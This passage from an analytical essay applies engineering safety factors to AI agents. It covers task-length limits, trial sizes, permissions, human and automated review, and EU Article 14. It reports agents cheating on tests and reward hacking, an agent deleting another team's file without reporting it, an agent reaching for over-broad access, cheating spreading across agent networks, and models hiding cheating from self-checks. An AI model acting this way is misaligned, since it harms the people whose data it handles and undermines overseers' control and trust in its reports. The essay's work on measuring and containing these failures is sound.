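Shorter tasks also may not always be easier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the data to determine how the time a task takes a human relates to its difficulty for an AI. Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily outside that range. An insurer that lowered its limit from 30 minutes to 3 might therefore avoid far fewer errors than any of the three formulas predicts. All the 99% limits in the table are in or close to the flat range.

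### Whether the risk rises or falls during a task

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant hazard. In 2026 he wrote that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" and that the hazard declines as a task goes on. If so, the risk of failure is highest in the first minutes, and shortening tasks reduces risk less than the constant-hazard formula suggests.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes this change of view and proves that the horizon curves cannot support it. Each task in the suite has only one length, so a curve drawn through them mixes how risk develops within a task with how tasks differ from one another. Ord himself had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

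Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant for each kind. The average success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62% on two-hour tasks, 52% on four-hour tasks and 47% on eight-hour tasks. It drops by 13 points between one and two hours but by only about 4 between four and eight. The decline slows because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks within the first few hours, so the remaining successes come from the easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that agents become more reliable once they have survived those hours.

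Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve can always come from tasks that each have a constant hazard if its slope is at most 1, or equivalently if the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the slope is below 1, the same curve could also come from tasks in which the hazard rises or falls. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these possibilities.

Repeated runs of the same task do add information. If tasks differ a lot, two runs of one task will tend to succeed or fail together. In Zhao's model, the chance that both succeed on a task of length t equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task of length

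2^(1/k) × t,

where k now describes the hazard within a task. With a constant hazard (k = 1), two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. Take an agent whose curve has a slope of 0.8, and give it tasks at its 50% horizon. Two runs will both succeed 36% of the time if the hazard is constant, 43% if it rises with k = 2, and 33% if it falls with k = 0.8. An evaluator can count these pairs.

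When Zhao applied this to METR's published runs, no version of the analysis gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. The main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models on the current suite. But that result held for only three of five models when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches, and for none of the ten when he used only tasks with measured human times.

The analysis also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with arithmetic chains, in which each step uses the previous answer. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. Most of this drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger drop. These are small models on an artificial task, but the results show that the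 assumption can fail.

The experiment also suggests that a time limit would help if each new task started from a correct value, which someone has to supply. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate fell back to roughly that of a short chain. Under a constant hazard, dividing a 16-hour task into 69 pieces of 14 minutes gives each piece a 99% chance of success, but the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99⁶⁹, or 50%, the same as for the undivided task. An integrator therefore gains nothing under this model by shortening tasks without checking each result.

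### Tasks that the model always fails

An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, as GPT-5 did. On METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% horizon at the time, the model succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

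A shorter time limit excludes the long tasks that a model always fails, but not the short ones. Suppose an insurer's model always fails on claims where the policyholder changed the cover halfway through the year, and these make up 2% of claims of every length. No time limit can then raise its success rate above 98%. Even a smaller share of such failures can shorten the limit considerably. In one of its alternative fits, METR assumed that models fail 1 task in 200 however easy the tasks are. With the same assumption, the 99% limit under a constant hazard falls from 14 minutes to 7, because these unavoidable failures make up half of the 1% of failures allowed.

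Sorting tasks by difficulty can achieve much more than shortening them. In the example of the easy and hard kinds, an integrator that couldn't tell them apart would have to limit all tasks to about 1.7 minutes for a 99% success rate. Sorting them would let it allow up to 87 minutes for easy tasks and 52 seconds for hard ones. In practice, it would give all the hard tasks to people.

An insurer can look for such differences by running the same closed claims several times. If the model sometimes gets a claim right and sometimes wrong, a second run may catch the error. If it is wrong every time, a second run will repeat the error, and the insurer should find out what those claims have in common. If it finds no pattern, it cannot exclude such claims in advance.

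### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks do. A 16-hour horizon on this suite therefore gives an insurer little idea of the horizon on claims work.

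Agents do much worse on real work than long time horizons might suggest. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested agents on real paid freelance projects, and the best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on only 2.5% of them. Models have improved a good deal since then, but the newest ones still fall short in other tests of everyday work.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's November update also included tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

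In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies with METR-style horizons for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The comparison is rough because the METR-style horizons are extrapolated from other benchmarks, not measured. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But even if the ratios are five times too high, the corrected ratios would still be larger than most safety factors in engineering.

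Another source of error is that an integrator applying a limit has to estimate how long a task would take a person before anyone has done it. METR compared its own advance estimates with measured times and concluded that 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length. If the errors are about equally common in both directions, one task in ten takes more than four times as long as estimated. The horizons also depend on similar estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

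A Eurocode committee would turn these into partial factors. For a 99% success rate, the lowest and highest values are:

| Source of uncertainty | Lowest factor | Highest factor |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 99% success | 69 | 423 |
| Error in estimating a task's length | 4 | 4 |
| From test tasks to real work | 33 | 41 |
| Product | about 9,100 | about 69,000 |

Dividing a 16-hour horizon by these products gives limits from 6 seconds down to less than 1 second. These limits are too pessimistic, because the worst cases will rarely coincide and Naam's ratios apply at 80%. Still, no useful task takes 6 seconds, and an integrator that wanted a longer limit would have to choose which factors to ignore. A factor of 1.5 is enough to derate a resistor because the manufacturer measured its capacity under nearly the same conditions in which it will be used.

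### Setting a limit from the integrator's own trials

An integrator that can test the model on its own work, much as engineers proof-load a bridge that has no plans, doesn't need most of these factors. If the insurer draws its test cases from its own claims, the test tasks differ from its real work only through changes over time. If it tests at the success rate it needs, it doesn't need a curve to extrapolate from 50%.

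The 3/n bound gives the approximate number of trials. The exact numbers for 95% confidence are:

| Required success rate | Trials if none fail | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

The model has to be considerably better than the target to be likely to pass. A model with a true failure rate of 1 claim in 200, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of handling 299 claims without an error. One that fails on 1 in 1,000 has a 74% chance. The insurer can allow for an error or two by planning a larger trial, but it must decide the number beforehand. If it keeps adding claims until the result looks good enough, the stated confidence no longer holds.

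Each trial also has to be a different claim. Running 50 claims six times each gives 300 results, but if the runs on each claim always agree, the results count as only 50 trials. With no errors, the insurer could then rule out only failure rates above 5.8%, rather than those above 1%. Repeated runs on a smaller sample are still useful for finding out which errors are consistent.

To turn the trials into a time limit, the insurer could sort closed claims by how long they took an adjuster, for example up to 10 minutes, 10 to 20 minutes and 20 to 40 minutes. It would test the shortest group first, go on to the next only if the model passed, and set the limit at the top of the last group passed. This order keeps the chance of approving any group that misses the target at 5%, which would rise if the insurer tested all the groups and picked out the successes. Passing three groups at a 99% target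 requires 897 claims without an error. New claims have no recorded time, so the insurer should sort the closed ones by the estimate staff would have made on the day the claim arrived, so that the test also covers mistakes in the estimates.

This much testing is reasonable only for short, frequent tasks. People would need about 50 hours to work through 299 ten-minute claims, and they have already done that work for closed claims. A software company that wanted to let an agent handle eight-hour jobs alone would need to test it on 299 such jobs, which is nearly 2,400 hours of work, and would probably have a different model before it finished. It could show 80% reliability with 14 jobs, which may be enough if a person examines every result.

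A large insurer could therefore justify a limit based on a 99% success rate for common kinds of claim, and repeat the trial for each new version. A small one might manage 90%. Neither could use this method for rare claims or for a rate of 99.99%. The limit would also depend only on how long a claim takes to handle, not on the amount paid, even though an adjuster can approve a €40,000 payment in five minutes.

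## Permissions and human review as margins on AI agents

A limit on task length does not limit how much damage an agent can do in the time allowed. An integrator can limit that damage by restricting the agent's permissions or having people review its work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not grow with its capability.

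Suppose the insurer gives its agent access to customer records to correct addresses, update policies and merge duplicate files. A mistake damages one record if the agent can edit only the record of the customer who made the request, but it could destroy thousands if the agent can delete records in bulk. Permissions therefore cap the harm from each failure. Review stops some failures before they take effect, but the ones reviewers miss do as much harm as they would have without review.

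A simple formula combines the two:

expected harm = runs × failure rate × share missed by review × harm per failure.

A run is one task from start to finish. If the agent does 2,000 runs a month and fails on 2% of them, reviewers miss 30% of the failures, and each missed failure costs €200 on average, the expected harm is

2,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 × €200 = €2,400 a month.

Tighter permissions that cut the average cost to €20 would reduce this to €240. To get the same result from review alone, reviewers would have to miss only 3% of failures.

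The cap is reliable only if the records system enforces it. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account, and an automated check stopped it (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Telling an agent what not to do is less dependable. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

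### What the formula assumes

Multiplying the four averages gives the right answer only if the quantities do not affect one another. For example, the formula assumes that reviewers catch expensive failures as often as cheap ones. Suppose nine failures in ten cost €10 and the tenth costs €1,910, so the average is still €200. If reviewers catch 75% of the cheap failures but only 25% of the expensive ones, they still miss 30% overall, but the expected harm is €5,820 a month instead of €2,400. A permission limit that made the expensive failure impossible would reduce the expected harm to €90 a month.

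Reports from users suggest that some AI agent incidents do far more harm than others. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated 40.7% of the incidents as harmless, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people probably report dramatic incidents more often than dull ones. If a significant incident does ten times as much harm as a minor one, and a severe incident ten times as much again, the severe ones account for about 62% of the total harm.

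The formula also assumes the failure rate is the same whether an agent works alone or with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Catching a cheat gave little protection if other agents could still see it, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. An insurer whose agents share a log of past work should therefore remove rejected work from the log, and should not assume that a failure rate measured on one agent applies to the group.

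The expected harm can be right even if runs don't fail independently, but an average doesn't show how the failures are spread out. An average of 40 failures a month could mean 40 every month, or 2,000 in one month out of 50 and none in the rest. At €200 each, the failures in that one month would cost €400,000 before review.

### Cheating rates as failure rates

An integrator that has not measured its agent's failure rate could start from a published one. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one case, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. An agent that maintains customer records could easily make a similar mistake.

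Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's cheating rate as the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Suppose the insurer wants at most 0.5% of runs to end in cheating that nobody catches. Reviewers must then catch at least

1 − 0.5% / cheating rate.

The table applies this to six of the 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rates missing from the tracker's front page.

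| Model | Cheating rate | Share that reviewers must catch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 94% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 97% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 99% |

Going from 94% to 99% cuts the share of cases reviewers are allowed to miss by a factor of about eight, from one in 16 at 8.0% to one in 126 at 62.8%.

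These rates are also uncertain. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's measured rate of 4.1%. Reviewers would have to catch 58% of cases at the lower end of that interval and 94% at the upper end.

### Which rate to assume for an undocumented model

An insurer that buys a finished agent may not know which model runs inside it. Knowing the developer would not help much, because scores vary widely among models from the same developer. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% while the later Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%. The four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

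A structural engineer would use a characteristic value, usually one with a 5% chance of a worse result. The worst result among the 20 tested models, 62.8%, comes close to this standard, because an unknown model drawn at random from the same population would have a 1 in 21 chance of cheating more than all 20. It is therefore the cautious assumption. But an undocumented model is not a random draw, and may well come from a developer that tests less than those in the table.

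On the other hand, 62.8% is probably far too high for ordinary work, because the test scenarios give the agent an opportunity to cheat and most address changes do not. If only one run in 20 offered a shortcut, the worst model would cheat in about 3.1% of runs, and reviewers would have to catch 84% of cases instead of 99%. Gemini 4 Neon would cheat in 0.4% of runs and meet the target without review. How much review the insurer needs depends heavily on how often shortcuts arise in its own work, which Gray Swan's test doesn't measure.

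How often a model cheats in tests also depends on the wording of the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess using its "own ability" while a chess program was available. Astra used the program in all 20 runs, but in none of the five runs where Hoang added a definition of "own ability" that stressed the model's own reasoning. Five runs alone rule out only rates above 45%, but the change suggests that some measured cheating is a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. Insurance staff also write vague instructions, so this kind of failure would occur in practice too.

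Estimates of cheating vary just as widely. Kouremetis found cheating in 33.0% of runs, while NIST, the American standards institute, had earlier found it in 0.3% of the logs it audited from a cybersecurity benchmark. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, five models each tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs.

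None of these figures can replace a trial on the insurer's own records. Until it runs one, the insurer can base permissions on the worst published rate or assume the model will fail, as medical device makers do when classifying software. The published rates are more useful for comparing models, since an insurer choosing between one at 0.8% and one at 62.8% needs little further analysis.

### What human reviewers catch

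The best recent figures on human review come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests. On its own, this rate is weak evidence of how well users review commands, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Measuring how many dangerous commands users catch requires knowing which commands are dangerous.

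Anthropic had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check that uses a language model to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

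Anthropic was arguing for replacing approval requests with this check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no work of their own to lose. People guarding their own customer records might do better, but they would have to do much better to meet the target of uncaught cheating in 0.5% of runs. If reviewers catch 13.6% of cheating, only a model that cheats in less than 0.58% of runs meets the target, and no model in the table does. If they catch 89%, the limit rises to about 4.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 falls just within it. These comparisons are only a rough guide, because catching a dangerous command is a different task from catching a cheat.

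The study also shows that human review adds little to the automated check. The check missed 116 commands, and people caught six of them. If human and automated misses were independent, people would have caught about 16. Together, the two would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

The check did worse in an earlier test, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Users know what they meant, so they are well placed to catch this kind of error if they are paying attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes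 to production systems themselves.

An insurer can measure its own reviewers in the same way, by slipping known errors into their queue and counting how many they reject. If the reviewers catch every one, 49 planted errors are enough to show a catch rate of at least 94% with 95% confidence, and 299 are enough to show 99%, as in the trials on closed claims. The insurer should spread the errors over weeks, because a queue full of mistakes would make reviewers unusually alert, and plant them late in the day as well as early.

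### Why more requests can mean fewer catches

In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of the drop may be because people who click quickly see more requests, so they make more of the late decisions. But approving dozens of harmless commands in a row also teaches people to expect another harmless one.

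A reviewer can therefore catch more errors by checking fewer changes. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 changes a day, ten of them wrong. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 and catches 5% of the errors will stop 0.5 errors a day on average. If the insurer instead sends only the 40 riskiest changes, which include five of the errors, a reviewer who catches 17% of those will stop 0.85 a day. The smaller queue stops more errors as long as it contains at least three of the ten.

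People may also pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. The 39% shows that people read the plans, but not that they catch more errors in them, since some of those rejections are surely matters of taste.

Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without approval. For 5% of users, the rule allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An integrator that relies on approval requests should therefore check whether its staff can disable them.

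### Reviewers who rely on the same model

A busy reviewer may read the agent's summary of a change instead of comparing the change with the customer's letter. If the agent misread the letter, its summary will probably contain the same mistake. If the summaries repeat 80% of the agent's errors, even a careful reviewer who reads only the summaries can catch at most 20%.

Asking the agent to check itself has a similar weakness. In the British study, models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked, and neither self-checks nor the models' written reasoning revealed every case. To account for this, Anthropic gives its automated check the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it should block. The check performed worse when Anthropic included the explanations and the results of the agent's actions.

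People can be swayed by a machine's advice in the same way, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies, many of them about software that advises doctors. When the software was wrong, its users were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people working without it. Human review helps most when the reviewer has evidence that the model did not produce, such as the original letter or a call to the customer.

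### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit each system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

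The article does not set a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch. A permission request with buttons to approve or reject lets a person override the system, but Anthropic's testers seldom did so when it mattered. A provider that wanted to show that its oversight is effective would need to test it with planted errors, which the article doesn't explicitly require.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not home insurance claims or the upkeep of customer records, so the insurer's agent would probably fall outside Article 14 even after the rules apply.

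### The observational method

Permissions can change after the first day. Ground engineers have a formal way to change a design as they learn more, called the observational method. Peck (1969) set it out in eight steps in *Advantages and Limitations of the Observational Method in Applied Soil Mechanics*. In *The Observational Method*, O'Brien, Liew and colleagues compare these steps with Eurocode 7, the European standard for foundations and other ground works. The 2004 edition of Eurocode 7 was the first code to allow the method explicitly.

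The engineers investigate the ground well enough to know its general nature, then assess the most probable conditions and the worst they can imagine. They design for the most probable conditions. Before work starts, they choose what to measure, calculate the values they expect in both cases, and plan a response to every significant deviation they can foresee. They then build, measure, and change the design to suit what they find.

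Suppose a crew is digging a deep pit beside an old building, and the building will crack if the pit's wall moves by 50 mm. In bad ground the wall could move 2 mm a day, and the crew needs five days to install extra props. They must therefore start installing them when the wall has moved

50 − 2 × 5 = 40 mm.

The 10 mm between the trigger and the limit is an additive safety margin, which the engineers calculate from how fast things can go wrong and how quickly they can respond. They do not need to know the probability that the ground is bad.

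O'Brien and colleagues list four requirements for using the method safely. The engineers must be able to get the critical measurements reliably and in time, and they must be able to carry out their prepared response in time. The ground and the structure must not be prone to sudden or progressive collapse. Everyone involved must support the method, because a contractor who resents a design change may delay it.

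### Widening and withdrawing permissions

The same calculation works for the insurer's records. Suppose staff can repair up to 1,000 wrong records before customers suffer, and the agent changes 200 records a day. Checking a sample takes two days and withdrawing the agent's access takes one, so up to 600 more records could go wrong after the trigger. The insurer must therefore withdraw access once it estimates that 400 records are wrong. If the agent changed 500 records a day, 1,500 could go wrong in those three days, and no trigger would leave enough time. The insurer would first have to limit the agent to fewer than 333 changes a day.

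The measurement has to be sensitive enough to detect a problem. Suppose staff check 50 random changes from each day and raise the alarm if at least three are wrong. If the agent normally gets 1% wrong, this produces a false alarm about once in 72 working days. If the error rate rises to 5%, the alarm has a 46% chance of going off on the first day and an 84% chance of going off within three days. An error rate of 20% would almost certainly trigger it on the first day. Slow detection matters less for small increases, because they do damage more slowly.

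Peck would start from the design that suits the most probable conditions, but an insurer with an undocumented model has little idea what those are. It can instead follow more cautious engineers, who start with a conventional design and relax it if the measurements are better than expected. The agent might at first only draft changes for staff to make. If few drafts need correcting, the insurer could let it change addresses by itself, and later merge duplicate files. Each permission needs its own record of success, since a thousand correct address changes are little evidence that the agent can merge files correctly. When the developer replaces the model, the insurer should go back to the first stage.

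In practice, users tend to widen permissions without any such rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, so some of them had moved from approving each step to watching for problems. This can work if they notice problems in time. But familiarity alone is a poor reason to widen permissions, and the study does not show how many of the agent's mistakes these users caught.

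If Claude Code's automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. This trigger is clear and works immediately, but it leaves the decision to a person, and in Anthropic's experiment people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did. If nobody is present, Claude Code stops instead, which is safer. An insurer that wants to be able to stop its agent also needs enough trained staff to take over the work.

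Some failures happen too suddenly for the observational method. Once an agent has emailed a customer's medical file to a stranger, withdrawing its access does not help, and earlier measurements may not have given any warning. Failures that spread from one agent to another, as in Vaid's networks, resemble progressive collapse. The insurer should not permit irreversible actions just because an agent has handled reversible ones well. It can block irreversible actions or have a person approve each one.

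Irreversible actions may be few enough for careful review. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. Claude did the classifying, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so an insurer's share could be quite different. At 0.8%, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a month would need approval for about 80, or about four each working day.
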